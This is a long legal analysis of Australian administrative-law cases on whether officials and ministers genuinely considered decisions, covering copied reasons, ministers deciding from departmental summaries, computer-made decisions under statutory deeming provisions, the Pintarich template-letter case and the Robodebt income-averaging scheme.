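A minister who already knows a file needs less time than one who has never seen it, and a dispute about one date takes less time to decide than a choice between a man's family and the national interest. The judges refused to turn earlier cases into a checklist, so there is no minimum number of minutes or pages. For the same reason, a fifty-second approval in a computer log is only a starting point for proving that an official failed to engage with the decision.

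Donnelly agrees that the minister failed to engage with the cases as a whole but finds the judgment paradoxical, because the judges went to some lengths to show that he had engaged actively with part of his task. This criticism has some merit. The men also complained that he had never considered whether it was in the national interest to act without a hearing. The judges rejected that complaint because he had said in his statements of reasons that it was, although they had refused to take the same statements at face value on the larger question. The best answer is probably the burden of proof, because the timeline showed that he could not have done everything described in the reasons but did not show which things he had left undone.

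### Reasons copied from one side

The Federal Court of Australia's *LVR (WA) Pty Ltd v Administrative Appeals Tribunal* (2012) concerned copied reasons rather than the time taken to decide. Two companies disputing tax assessments before the tribunal had filed 77 lever arch files of documents. The Commissioner of Taxation asked the tribunal to dismiss their case because they had not followed its directions about how to file. The companies responded with an affidavit from a Mr Schokker, sworn three days before the hearing. The tribunal dismissed the case in 59 paragraphs, and had copied about 95 per cent of them from the Commissioner's written submissions without saying so.

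The judges said that copying on this scale would by itself raise a serious concern that the tribunal had not considered the case for itself. They did not have to decide whether it was enough, because the tribunal's reasons also never mentioned the Schokker affidavit. The Commissioner's submissions dealt with the affidavit only in paragraphs 70 and 71, which the tribunal had not copied. A judge at first instance had thought the omission proved nothing, since a tribunal need not discuss every piece of evidence. The appeal judges saw the omission differently because they knew where the text came from. The tribunal had adopted an argument that one side had written largely without regard to the other side's answer, and the judges set its decision aside.

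Officials who decide hundreds of similar claims often copy standard paragraphs into their reasons. The High Court held in *Wu Shan Liang* that a routine formula does not invalidate a decision if it guides the official's steps and reveals no legal error, but it does not save a decision if the official uses it to hide an error. In *LVR* the judges listed factors that help to distinguish these situations: where the text came from, how much of it there was, whether it was controversial and up to date, and whether the decision-maker had acknowledged the source. They also asked whether the text dealt with the person's own circumstances, especially whether the person was telling the truth. Unlike background on a country's politics, a finding that a particular person is lying cannot be reused in other cases.

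In *Ultimate Vision Inventions Pty Ltd v Innovation and Science Australia* (2023), a Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia decided the point that *LVR* had left open, at least for a tribunal that must consider a case afresh. The tribunal had largely reproduced one party's submissions without attribution. The judges found that it had constructively failed to perform its task, meaning it had produced a decision without doing the job the law gave it.

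### Reasons written afterwards

Ministers commonly sign reasons that their staff have drafted, and the law allows this if the minister really adopts them. But Justice Allsop pointed out in 2004 that a minister who signs a draft without considering it, because she trusts its author, may not have made the decision herself. This is hard to prove. In *Folau* (2017), the immigration minister had cancelled Mr Folau's visa. For about 15 months, he had signed every draft statement of reasons in cases of this kind without changing a word. The judges found the practice troubling, but Mr Folau still lost. The minister had received all the relevant papers, chosen to decide the case personally, marked the option to cancel and signed the reasons at the time. The judges treated these acts as his own statements that he had decided for the reasons given, and a suspicious pattern in other cases did not outweigh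 them.

*Stambe v Minister for Health* had the opposite outcome, largely because the reasons came later. Dominic Stambe owned two pharmacies in Mount Waverley, Victoria. A competitor wanted to open a 24-hour pharmacy less than 250 metres from both, although the rules normally required 500 metres. The health minister, who could override the rules, invited Stambe to comment, and the Act then required him to consider the response. Stambe's lawyer sent 19 pages, which the department attached to a briefing note and summarised in three short dot points.

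The minister approved the new pharmacy on 1 November 2017. After Stambe asked for reasons, departmental staff drafted a statement in consultation with lawyers, and the minister signed it unchanged on 21 November. Only the last three of its 60 paragraphs explained why he made the decision. The statement listed Stambe's response among the documents attached to the briefing, which the minister said he had "considered".

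Justice Mortimer was willing to infer that the minister had read the briefing note. Ministers are given such notes to make decisions, and government would be hard to run if courts demanded proof each time that a minister had read one. But she would not infer that he had read the attachments. He had given no evidence, and the departmental officer who gave evidence had apparently not been present when he made the decision. Reasons written by other people three weeks later, with litigation in prospect, were poor evidence of what he had read on the day. She relied on a 2003 judgment in which Justice French insisted that a statement of reasons must give the true reasons, not a version with the errors removed.

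This finding decided most of the case, because if the minister had read only the note, he could not have considered anything in Stambe's response that the note left out. Mortimer compared the documents and found nine matters that the note and the reasons had omitted, misstated or barely mentioned. They included a survey of 127 customers, the argument that "reasonable access" to medicines does not mean access around the clock, and Stambe's denial of the claim the minister had asked him to comment on. She did not say that any of these arguments was right. According to Couper (2019), in *Judicial review*, the court later set the approval aside and ordered the minister to invite Stambe to comment again and then make a new decision.

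The comparison in *Stambe* worked because so much was missing. One omission usually proves little. An earlier Full Court had held in *Bat Advocacy* (2011) that when the reasons don't mention a matter, a court may infer that the official overlooked it, but need not. An official can consider a point, find that it has no significance and leave it out of the reasons. The inference is stronger when the point was important and the person had argued it clearly.

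### Consequences noted but not weighed

Sometimes the reasons do mention the point, and the complaint is that the official did nothing with it. Five judges of the Federal Court considered such a complaint in *Minister for Home Affairs v Omar* (2019), which Honnery discusses. Where a person says clearly that they may suffer harm in their home country, and the claim is significant, the decision-maker must consider whether that harm is "another reason" to restore the visa. The official must therefore do more than record the person's fear of harm, and must relate it to the question under the Act and decide whether it changes the answer.

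Other judges had been moving towards the same view. In 2018 Justice Flick warned that a minister who acknowledges a submission "without more" may expose the decision to challenge. In *Hands*, also decided in 2018, the minister had found that a man who had lived in Australia since he was three might suffer "some" hardship, and only in the "short term", if he had to leave. The Full Court quashed the decision. Chief Justice Allsop wrote that where the consequences may be devastating, the duty "must be approached confronting what is being done to people".

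That sentence comes close to the line between process and merits. A court may ask whether an official understood that deportation would separate a man from everyone he knew, but it cannot require the official to be moved by this. Vague words such as "hardship" are useful evidence for an applicant because they fit almost any case and so do not show that the official understood this one. After *Plaintiff M1/2021*, though, an applicant needs to show more than bland language. The majority accepted a very short description of a very grave claim, and allowed officials to leave part of the assessment to another process if they give a rational reason.

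### A minister who had help and used it

The Northern Territory Supreme Court's decision in *Mpwerempwer Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v Minister for Territory Families & Urban Housing* (2024) shows how an argument about time can fail. The company Fortune Agribusiness wanted to grow fruit and vegetables on Singleton Station, a cattle property about 380 kilometres north of Alice Springs. The project would eventually need 40,000 megalitres of groundwater a year from 144 bores. The Aboriginal corporation represented the native title holders, who feared that a falling water table would damage sacred sites and reduce the number of animals they hunted.

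A water official granted the licence in April 2021. The corporation asked for a ministerial review, and in July the environment minister referred the matter to an expert panel for advice. Another minister, acting as delegate, then granted the licence with additional and amended conditions. The corporation argued that she could not have made a reasonable decision on so much material in the time she had.

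Justice Barr rejected the argument. The department and the review panel had done a great deal of the preparatory work, but he found clear evidence of an active intellectual process in the minister's very detailed reasons. One of her conditions also suggests that she engaged with the decision. The original licence had set the first stage of the project at two years and the panel had recommended five, but she chose three. The judge dealt with that choice under a different ground, but an official who merely signs what advisers give her would not usually choose her own figure.

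Detailed reasons are good evidence that a decision-maker considered the matter only so far as the court can connect the reasons to that person. That connection, more than the number of hours each minister had, distinguishes *Mpwerempwer* from *Carrascalao*. In *Carrascalao* the reasons were a departmental draft that existed before the minister saw the file, and the timeline made their claims hard to believe. In *Mpwerempwer* nothing comparable undermined the reasons, so the judge could rely on them.

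### The questions a court asks

In a challenge of this kind, a court asks roughly the following questions, in this order:

1. What exactly did the law require the official to consider? In *Stambe* it was one person's response to an invitation, and in *Carrascalao* it was the merits of the case as a whole. The answer fixes what the applicant has to prove.
2. What material did the official have, and when did it arrive?
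3. How much work did the task involve, and was there time to do it? The court allows for proper help from staff and for what the official already knew.
4. Who wrote the reasons, when, and from what source? Reasons that the official wrote or adopted at the time carry more weight than a later draft or a copy of one side's argument.
5. Do the reasons deal with the important points in the material? The court looks for significant omissions, and for claims that the official recorded without deciding what they were worth.
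6. Has the official given evidence? If not, the court may draw more confidently any inference that the other facts already support.
7. Does all of this clearly prove that the official failed to read, identify, understand or evaluate what the law required? If the evidence is evenly balanced, the applicant loses.
8. Could the decision realistically have been different? This is the materiality test from *LPDT*.

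## 2001 to 2021: computers given power to decide, and decisions without a deciding mind

Each of these questions assumes that an official made the decision. From 2001 the Australian Parliament passed a series of provisions that let computer programs make decisions instead, including some that the law had required a person to consider. Parliament did not explain what would happen to the duty to consider when no official looked at the case.

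### How Parliament gave decisions to computers

Section 495A of the *Migration Act 1958*, which dates from 2001 according to LSJ's *Computer says no*, allows the immigration minister to arrange for the use of computer programs "under the Minister's control" for migration decisions. The section's wording, which appears in Migration Alliance's *DIBP administrative decisions by computer* (2014), lets a program make any decision that the minister may or must make under the migration law, and "exercise any power, or comply with any obligation" that the minister has under that law. Under the second part of the section, the deeming provision, the program's decision counts as the minister's own.

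Section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* also dates from 2001 and is shorter. *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism* (Jobberns and Guihot 2024) quotes its text. The head of the department, the Secretary, may use computer programs to make any decision that the Secretary may make under social security law, as long as the programs stay "under the Secretary's control". A decision that a program makes in this way "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". Most later provisions follow the same pattern but name a different office-holder.

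Jobberns and Guihot found 35 federal Acts and other instruments with provisions of this kind. They searched the federal register for phrases such as "use of computer programs", so they may have missed a provision with unusual wording. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins 2018) cites a journalist's list from 2017 that had 29. The subjects include citizenship, patents, child support, medicines and business names.

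Parliament hardly discussed most of the 35 provisions. Thirteen came in omnibus bills that also changed a lot of unrelated law. In 2012 one such bill added a provision on child support, and Senator Fifield told the Senate that he might ask the minister at the next budget hearings what the practice involved. Jobberns and Guihot found no record that anybody asked. Only three provisions, all on veterans' compensation, limit what a program may decide. They date from 2017, when members of parliament already had the Robodebt controversy in mind, and they prevent a program from rejecting a veteran's claim that the government is liable for an injury.

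Elsewhere the limits come from departmental policy. In *Question Taken on Notice* (2012), a written answer to a senator, the Department of Immigration and Citizenship relied on section 495A for SkillSelect, which invites skilled workers to apply for visas. Its successor, Home Affairs, told The Koala News (*Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*) that its computer-assisted processes include granting student visas, but that a human officer always makes the decision to refuse one. Michael Pezzullo, then head of Home Affairs, called this his "golden rule" in 2018. A later head could abandon the rule without asking Parliament, because section 495A does not distinguish between granting a visa and refusing it.

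### Whose decision it is, and who has to consider

Suppose the Act in the security guard's case requires the department head to consider the guard's representations before cancelling a licence, and also contains a provision like section 6A. A program cancels the licence because of an entry in a criminal record, and neither the program nor any person processes the guard's six-page letter.

The department could argue that Parliament chose to let a program decide, knew that programs do not think, and so must have accepted that nobody would consider the letter. The guard could answer that the provision establishes only that the decision belongs to the head of the department. On that argument, every other condition of the power still applies, and the cancellation is unlawful because the letter played no part in it.

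The courts have not chosen between these readings. Jobberns and Guihot cite the legal scholar Will Bateman's view that orthodox statutory interpretation gives priority to the deeming words, even where they conflict with older public law doctrine. They also cite Justice Melissa Perry of the Federal Court of Australia, who asks whether a program can make a decision at all and, if it cannot, whether the decision-maker is the Secretary, the computer or the programmer. Cases may be scarce partly because, as Perry suggests in her speech *iDecide*, people affected by automated systems, and their advisers, may not know that an agency has used one.

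The answer may differ between the two Acts. A duty to consider someone's representations is an obligation, and section 495A lets a program "comply with any obligation". The minister could therefore argue that a program fulfils this duty for him by processing the representations. The Secretary would find that argument harder to make, because section 6A mentions only decisions.

However, neither section makes the program's decision lawful. If the law treats a decision as the Secretary's, it naturally follows that the decision must meet the same conditions as any other the Secretary makes. The explanatory memorandum for a similar provision in the *Paid Parental Leave Act 2010* supports this reading, stating that the deeming words ensure "that a computer-generated decision is subject to review". Review would achieve little if those words also removed the conditions that a court checks.

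The guard therefore seems to have the better argument. But it is hard to see how a program of the kind Parliament had in mind in 2001 could "understand and evaluate" a letter about a conviction. If courts insist that it must, the provisions will be of little use for any power that requires someone to consider representations. Perhaps Parliament should have said so, but the debates contain almost nothing on the point.

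Several tribunal cases have involved these provisions without settling the question. In *Kampf* (2013), the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, then the federal merits review body, accepted that a computer's decision about whether a person was an Australian resident was valid under section 6A. In a 2014 case, the companies regulator's program for business names had treated "Cairnscrete Pumping" as not "nearly identical" to the registered name "Cairns Concrete Pumping". The tribunal member thought this "quite absurd" but thought the legislation compelled him to affirm the decision.

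*Paoli* (2021) ended better for the applicant. She had not answered computer-generated notices about her pension, and her payments stopped automatically. The tribunal found special circumstances and used a discretion to relieve her of the cancellation. A person considered her circumstances only after the pension had stopped, and only because she had applied for review.

These provisions give little help to an officer who signs what a program recommends. According to its explanatory memorandum, the child support provision covers fully automated decisions, not cases where an official makes the final decision using information from a computer. Jobberns and Guihot think the statutory words are wide enough to cover both. Even if they are right, an official who makes a decision personally does not need a rule attributing it to someone, and the ordinary duty to consider applies.

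### A tax debt and a template letter

The leading Australian case on whether a decision needs a human mind concerned a letter that a tax officer produced from a template and did not read. It did not involve a deeming provision. Justice Tracey, the trial judge, set out the facts in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017).

Joseph Pintarich had not lodged his tax returns on time for four years. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement for $1,156,787.72, including about $821,000 in tax and about $335,000 in general interest charge, which builds up on unpaid tax. His accountant asked the Office to remit, or waive, all of the interest. The law allows this only if the Commissioner of Taxation, or an official acting for him, is satisfied of certain matters, such as that special circumstances make it fair and reasonable.

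The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who spoke to Pintarich by telephone in early December. Pintarich described a long divorce and said he could not pay both the tax and the interest. By Pintarich's account, Celantano told him that if he could pay by February 2015 "then it will all be over and done with", and Pintarich replied that he wanted this in writing to take to the bank. Celantano, however, recorded in his note of the call that the Office required the tax of $821,762.75 in full "whilst we consider the remission of general interest charge". Tracey thought the two accounts were compatible, because the men may have meant different things by "it".

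On Monday 8 December the Office sent Pintarich a letter. Celantano had typed some details into what he called a "template bulk issue letter", one of hundreds available to him, and a computer system had produced the text. He did not read the letter before it went out. In it the Office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included an estimated amount of interest. The figure was $17,352.68 more than the tax and nearly $318,000 less than the November debt. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest got there.

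Pintarich's bank lent him the money on the basis of the letter, and he paid the full amount on the due date. Meanwhile, the Office kept sending him statements of account that showed a growing balance. When his accountant asked about this in February 2015, Celantano replied that he was still reviewing the request to waive the interest.

In May 2015 the Office refused to waive most of the interest and demanded $344,604.90. In August it refused again and told Pintarich that it had issued the December letter in error. On 13 May 2016, after another request, a Deputy Commissioner agreed to waive part of the interest. He accepted that the payout figure might be misleading and that Pintarich had borrowed money because of it, but thought Pintarich should have realised from the later statements that he still owed interest.

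Pintarich asked the Federal Court to set aside the 2016 decision, although it was more generous than the refusals in 2015. He argued that the Office had already waived the interest in December 2014, so it had nothing left to decide. Tracey dismissed the case. In his view, Celantano had never decided to waive the interest, and the letter did not deal with that request.

### The two elements of a decision

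In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Pintarich's appeal by two judges to one. All three judges thought Tracey had misread the letter. Its natural meaning was that the Office would accept $839,115.43 in place of the whole November debt.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, held that the letter was not enough. For the Office to waive the interest, there had to be "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and "an objective manifestation of that conclusion". The letter met the second requirement, but nobody had met the first. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich until 30 January to pay, but had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he believed he could not waive more than $75,000. He was wrong, since the limit was only an internal policy, but his belief helped to show what he had been thinking. Pintarich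 did not challenge these findings of fact on appeal.

The majority took the two elements from Justice Finn's 1999 judgment in a refugee case, *Semunigus*. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the registry staff, and the court had to decide whether new submissions that the applicant's adviser sent later that day came too late. Everyone agreed that the member had made up his mind, so the dispute was only about the outward act that made his conclusion final. In *Pintarich* there was plainly an outward act, but no conclusion had been reached. Moshinsky and Derrington thought the same general description fitted, though they accepted that it might not apply to every issue.

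The majority had to deal with one case that pointed the other way. Two organisations had applied to the Shire of Broome to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day, and the shire granted one application. A Western Australian court held that in doing so the shire had refused the other, even if nobody had consciously thought about refusing it. The majority distinguished the case because it concerned a right to review, and because granting one application necessarily meant refusing the other.

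Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that Finn had described what usually happens, but did not think it could serve as a test for every case. He thought a court should ask whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority to waive the interest, the Office had given him the request, and he meant to send a letter in response. Kerr compared him to an officer who dictates a letter, gets back a version with the wrong text, and signs and sends it without checking.

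Kerr pointed out that a court order is still an order even if it does not express what the judge intended. The judge may be able to correct it, but cannot declare that it was never made. He also thought it artificial to disregard what the letter conveyed about interest when the Office accepted that the rest recorded a real decision about the payment date. He was also concerned about the bank, which had relied on the letter in lending money and was not a party to the case.

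Academics mostly quote a different part of his judgment, about technology. Kerr wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because agencies now make some decisions without any human mental input. He was sceptical of the majority's view that the facts were unusual and such a mistake was "unlikely to arise very often", given how much officials and automated systems now depend on each other.

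On 17 October 2018 the High Court refused special leave, the permission needed to appeal to it, because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success. The refusal left the majority's ruling in place but did not make the two elements High Court precedent. Senator Eric Abetz then asked the heads of the Tax Office how taxpayers could rely on its letters. According to Huggins, one of them, Neil Olesen, agreed that the letter was not a good look and promised steps to make computer-generated letters more reliable.

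### What the majority's rule protects

The majority's rule gives effect to the requirement that an official think about the decision. Parliament allowed the Commissioner to waive interest only when satisfied of certain matters, and a template cannot form that view. It would be strange for courts to require active thought from an official who refuses a request but treat a mistake in a form letter as validly granting one.

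The rule can also help the person who receives a letter. If a department's system mistakenly sends the guard a cancellation notice when no official has decided to cancel the licence, the guard still has the licence. On Kerr's approach, the notice might count as a decision, in which case the guard would have to get it set aside.

The main objection is that an agency can disown a letter by proving what an official was thinking, which the recipient cannot know. The majority answered that an agency would usually need evidence to do this. The evidence in this case was good, because Celantano had made his notes before any dispute arose and had kept working on the request afterwards. In another case the court might have only an officer's recollection, given years later on behalf of the agency that employs them. Courts have been slow to accept a minister's signed account of his own thinking when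 other evidence contradicts it, and they should be equally careful with an officer's recollection.

A practitioner writing for The Tax Institute (2018) found the question whether a decision existed intellectually engaging but "practically of no help" in running a modern tax system. Taxpayers act on letters, and Pintarich had asked for one to show his bank. Huggins adds in *Addressing Disconnection* (2021) that the ruling leaves a gap, because the courts expect a human mental process but no rule requires the official to read the computer's output before it goes out.

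Huggins also discusses a warning by other scholars that the ruling gives agencies a "perverse incentive". The 1977 Act on judicial review applies to decisions, so if a decision needs a mental process, an agency that removed people from its decision-making altogether might put its actions beyond review under that Act. The constitutional route to the High Court may not be available either, because courts have held that it applies to officers who are natural persons.

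This is a reasonable worry, but it goes beyond what the case decided. The system printed a sentence that should not have been in the letter. It did not decide whether to waive interest, and nobody at the Tax Office had designed the template to do that. Kerr's own comparison with a dictated letter shows that the same dispute could have arisen with a typist. Where a deeming provision applies, the program's output counts as a decision by a named person, so Parliament has already answered the question that divided the judges. The danger is greatest where an agency automates a decision without such a provision.

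### No decision, or a decision without consideration

In *Pintarich* the majority found there was no decision to waive the interest. In cases such as *Tickner* and *Carrascalao* there was a decision, and the complaint was that the minister had not properly considered something first. Both problems involve a lack of thought, but they have different legal consequences.

| | No decision | A decision without consideration |
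|---|---|---|
| What exists | A letter or notice with no decision behind it | A decision in fact, though it may have no legal force |
| What the affected person has to prove | That nobody with authority reached a conclusion | That the official did not consider a mandatory matter, and usually that this could have changed the result |
| What a court can do | Declare that the person's position has not changed, or order the agency to make an overdue decision | Set the decision aside, usually so that an official can decide again |
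| What the agency can do | Make its first decision | Defend the decision, or in some cases treat it as invalid and decide again |

The first column is usually better for somebody facing a cancellation, because they keep what they had and need not show that the error was material, but it is usually worse for somebody who has received good news. Pintarich had paid and borrowed on the basis that his request had succeeded, and the court's finding meant that the Office had been free to refuse it.

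The taxpayer might have lost even if Kerr's view had prevailed. In *Bhardwaj* (2002), the High Court accepted that an official body may sometimes treat its own decision as having no legal effect, and decide the matter again, if the decision contains a jurisdictional error. On Kerr's approach, Celantano had decided to waive the interest, but without considering any of the matters that the Act required, which looks like a jurisdictional error. The Commissioner chose not to run this argument, and Kerr held that the court could not decide the appeal on a ground that the Commissioner had disowned. An agency that did run it would have to prove that its own decision was unlawful. That would be fairer than letting the agency deny that the decision existed, but the taxpayer could still end up owing the money.

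Pintarich's real complaint was that he had relied on a promise, which judicial review does not deal with directly. At the appeal hearing, the judges asked his lawyers whether they wanted to argue contract or estoppel, the rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. The lawyers then applied to add both grounds, but all three judges refused because the Commissioner might have called different evidence if Pintarich had raised them at the trial. Kerr thought the new grounds were "not without potential merit". The case therefore does not decide whether a taxpayer who argues estoppel from the start could hold the Office to a computer-generated letter.

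### Robodebt: a conclusion without evidence

In 2016, Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian welfare benefits, introduced a scheme commonly called Robodebt to recover money from people it believed it had overpaid. An automated system compared the income they had reported with Tax Office records.

A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but Centrelink took an annual figure from the Tax Office. If the figures did not match, Centrelink asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes for periods six or more years earlier. If the person did not provide evidence, the system divided the annual income evenly between the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

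An example with invented figures and a simplified benefit shows the error. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit of $500 each time. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. The rules let a claimant earn $100 a fortnight without penalty and reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above that. Her annual income is $26,000, which is an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The system applies that average to the fortnights in which she earned nothing:

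| For each fortnight on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $450 |
| Correct benefit | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |
| **Debt for 13 fortnights** | **$0** | **$5,850** |

She owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of $5,850. The average would have been right if she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, but many people on benefits move in and out of work or have irregular hours.

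Centrelink matched data before 2016, but its compliance officers reviewed the mismatches by hand. According to Huggins, they dealt with about 20,000 a year. After the change, the system produced about 20,000 notices a week, and Centrelink sent more than a million initial letters between July 2016 and April 2019. It had removed the officers' checks and left recipients to find their old payslips. Some paid because they assumed that Centrelink must be right. When people challenged their debts, Centrelink often could not show that they owed the money, and Jobberns and Guihot report that it reduced or cancelled at least 20,000 debts.

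Merits review, in which a tribunal can correct only the cases that people bring to it, did little to stop the scheme. Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), in *Automated States*, report that external tribunals corrected 0.05 per cent of wrong debts, and attribute the wider failure to the government having "gamed" the review system.

Deanna Amato brought her case in the Federal Court instead. On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. On 27 November, Justice Davies made orders in *Amato v Commonwealth* that the government had agreed to. The orders recorded that Centrelink had no "probative material" for a debt it calculated from averaged tax data, meaning no material that could logically prove the debt. Because the parties had agreed, the court gave no full judgment on the scheme.

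A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, followed on behalf of the people Centrelink had pursued. The government agreed to settle it in November 2020, for a reported $1.2 billion. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021, by which time it was worth at least $1.8 billion, according to Huggins. Murphy called the scheme a "shameful chapter" and "a massive failure of public administration", and wrote that its faults should have been obvious to the senior public servants in charge and to the responsible minister at different points. He was deciding whether the settlement was fair to the people in the class, so he did not rule on how much thought an official must give to a debt.

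Robodebt illustrates the legal ground that a decision-maker had no evidence for a finding the power required. Under the *Social Security Act 1991*, a person owes a debt only if certain facts exist, and the government has to establish them. An average cannot show what a person earned in a particular fortnight, so there was no logical basis for concluding that the person owed the money. Lawyers may call this error "no evidence" or legal irrationality. Critics also had good arguments about procedural fairness, which a Senate committee made in 2017, but the *Amato* orders rested on the lack of evidence.

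This is a different error from failing to consider. An official could have spent an hour thinking about the woman's $1,000 average and still had no evidence of what she earned in any one fortnight. Human checking mattered because a compliance officer could have noticed the problem and asked an employer for payslips. Only confirming that the system had divided $26,000 by 26 would have left the error uncorrected.

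For the same reason, a deeming provision could not have made the debts valid. Writers disagree about whether the scheme relied on one. Huggins cites section 6A as the authority for automated decisions in social security, while Jobberns and Guihot write that Robodebt did not involve any of the provisions they studied. Even if section 6A applied, it would only have treated each debt decision as the Secretary's, and the Secretary would have had no better evidence than the computer used.

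## 2022 to 2024: when a minister may rely on a summary

Ministers still make some decisions themselves, usually from a folder that their department has prepared. Two earlier cases left room for argument about how much of the folder they have to read. In *Peko-Wallsend* (1986), judges accepted that a minister could work from a departmental summary, but in *Tickner* (1995), the minister lost because he had relied on other people's accounts of what the public had written. In 2021 an immigration minister read 28 pages of a folder but not the other 213, and the dispute over his decision reached the High Court.

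### Two tabs and a photograph

*To Cut a Long Story Short* (McClure and Theodorakakos, 2025), a case note in the *Adelaide Law Review*, describes the case of Joseph McQueen, a former American marine who had lived in Australia for 22 years. He went to prison for drug offences, and in November 2019 a delegate cancelled his visa, as the Migration Act required. He then made representations under the section at issue in *Plaintiff M1/2021*, which lets the minister or a delegate restore a visa if there is "another reason" to do so. He wrote mostly about his partner and children and the racism he feared they would face in the United States.

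Justice Colvin, the trial judge in the Federal Court of Australia, recorded that more than a year passed before the minister's office asked for a brief on the case. In that time the Western Australian parole board approved McQueen's release because it did not think he would be an unacceptable risk to the community, but he went into immigration detention instead.

The brief contained a 13-page submission, of which about seven pages summarised what McQueen and his supporters had written. A 15-page draft statement of reasons for refusing him came with it. These were followed by 213 pages of original documents and other material, including his handwritten forms, letters from his family, medical reports and the parole board's decision. The department had put "sign here" tabs on the decision page and on the draft reasons.

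The minister, Alex Hawke, received the folder at Parliament House in Canberra at about 10 am on 13 April 2021. He refused to restore the visa at about 4.20 pm the next day, at his home in Sydney. To prove the decision, his lawyers produced a photograph of the folder lying open on somebody's lap under the steering wheel of a car, but nobody explained who had taken the photograph or why.

Colvin found that Hawke had read the submission and the draft reasons but none of the originals. On appeal, three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2022). They relied on several pieces of evidence, none of which was enough alone. Reading the originals would have taken at least an hour, and Hawke had made his decision in a day and a half that also included parliamentary business, a drive to Sydney and a night's sleep.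 He had made no marks on the attachments. In the brief, the request to circle an outcome came before the reasons for it, and there was no instruction to read what McQueen had written.

The minister signed reasons stating twice that he had considered the representations and supporting documents. The appeal judges did not think he had been dishonest. He had probably treated the summary as if it were the representations, as the official who drafted the reasons had done.

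Colvin rejected McQueen's more serious allegation, that the minister had rubber-stamped his officials' decision. He found that Hawke had read the draft reasons and satisfied himself that they matched his own. The courts therefore had to decide whether a minister who makes up his own mind may do so from a summary alone.

### The case for reading the originals

In the Federal Court of Australia, Justices Mortimer, Banks-Smith and O'Sullivan began with the purpose of representations under this section. The person has already lost the visa and usually cannot pass the character test, so their only remaining chance is to change the decision-maker's mind. If the minister reads only a summary, the official who wrote it makes the person's case for them. The justices also stressed that the power affected McQueen's liberty, because after a refusal he would stay in detention until the government removed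 him from the country.

The minister decided McQueen's case personally, and the Act does not allow merits review of such decisions. If a delegate had refused him, McQueen could have sought that review, with a hearing and fresh evidence. Instead, his representations would "stand or fall as they are". The judges reasoned that a minister who took away the protection of merits review had to read the representations. If he did not want to spend the time, he could leave the whole decision to a delegate.

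The judges tested this by imagining that a delegate had kept the case. They thought it would be irrational to suppose that Parliament meant a delegate to have junior officers summarise the representations and then decide without looking at the originals. The minister was performing the same task under the same section, so they thought the same rule applied to him.

The judges also compared the summary with the originals. McQueen had told his story chronologically, but officials had divided it among the headings of a ministerial direction that did not bind the minister. His partner had written on 11 June 2020 asking that he be allowed home on parole, and the next day he was in detention. The summary combined her letter with her other statements, so a reader would miss the timing. It also reduced years of repeated pleas to a "rather bland" account. The judges accepted that the minister did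 not have to find any of this persuasive, but thought he had to consider whether it was.

The judges did not require the minister to read every word, since some documents might be repetitive or irrelevant. This made the duty more practical but harder to define, because the judges did not explain how a court should decide how much a minister may skip.

### Whose knowledge and whose decision

The government's argument assumed that a department's knowledge counts as the minister's own, as Justice Brennan had accepted in *Peko-Wallsend*. Lord Diplock had justified this in the English case *Bushell v Environment Secretary* on the grounds that ministers change while departments remain, and that Parliament gives powers to a minister as the holder of an office with a permanent staff.

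McQueen's lawyers argued in *Respondent's Submissions* (2023) that the courts had developed this rule out of fairness to citizens, who should not lose because their letter to the department never reached the minister's desk. On this reading, the rule stops a minister from pleading ignorance of a letter but does not excuse him from reading it. The lawyers also argued that the government was wrong to reason that if a bad summary makes a decision invalid, a good one makes it valid.

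In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs v Viane* (2021), the High Court of Australia upheld a minister's decision even though his only evidence for some findings was the draft reasons his department had written. A man born in American Samoa had said that his partner and child would struggle if the family had to move there. The minister found that many people in American Samoa and Samoa spoke English, and that health care, education and some welfare were available. The court held that a minister may use personal or specialised knowledge, or commonly known facts, and may adopt what the department has learned over the years.

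The court required some evidence for any finding that goes beyond such knowledge. A minister may know which languages people speak in Samoa, but he cannot know in advance how dangerous a particular applicant is. The judges also confirmed that a minister may sign reasons drafted by an official only if they "actually reflect" why the minister made the decision. On Colvin's findings, Hawke's reasons met that test. They were wrong about what Hawke had read in preparation, but the explanation of why he refused was his own.

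A minister who uses a summary still makes the decision, whereas under delegation or the *Carltona* principle an official makes it.

| | Delegation | *Carltona* principle | Departmental help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The delegate, in their own name | An official, on the minister's behalf | The minister |
| When the law allows it | The Act permits the minister to delegate | Parliament cannot have expected the minister to do the work personally | Ordinarily, unless the Act requires the minister to read something directly |
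| Who has to consider the representations | The delegate | The official who decides | The minister, who may learn of them from a summary |

The High Court of Australia's *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023) shows a limit on the help officials may give a minister. The Migration Act let the minister replace a tribunal's decision with a more favourable one in the public interest, but only the minister could use this power. In 2016 a minister instructed officials to send him only cases with "unique or exceptional circumstances" and to close the rest themselves. Martin Davis, a British man who arrived in 1997, had lived in Australia for years mistakenly believing he was a permanent resident. An assistant director decided that his case was not exceptional, so the minister never saw it.

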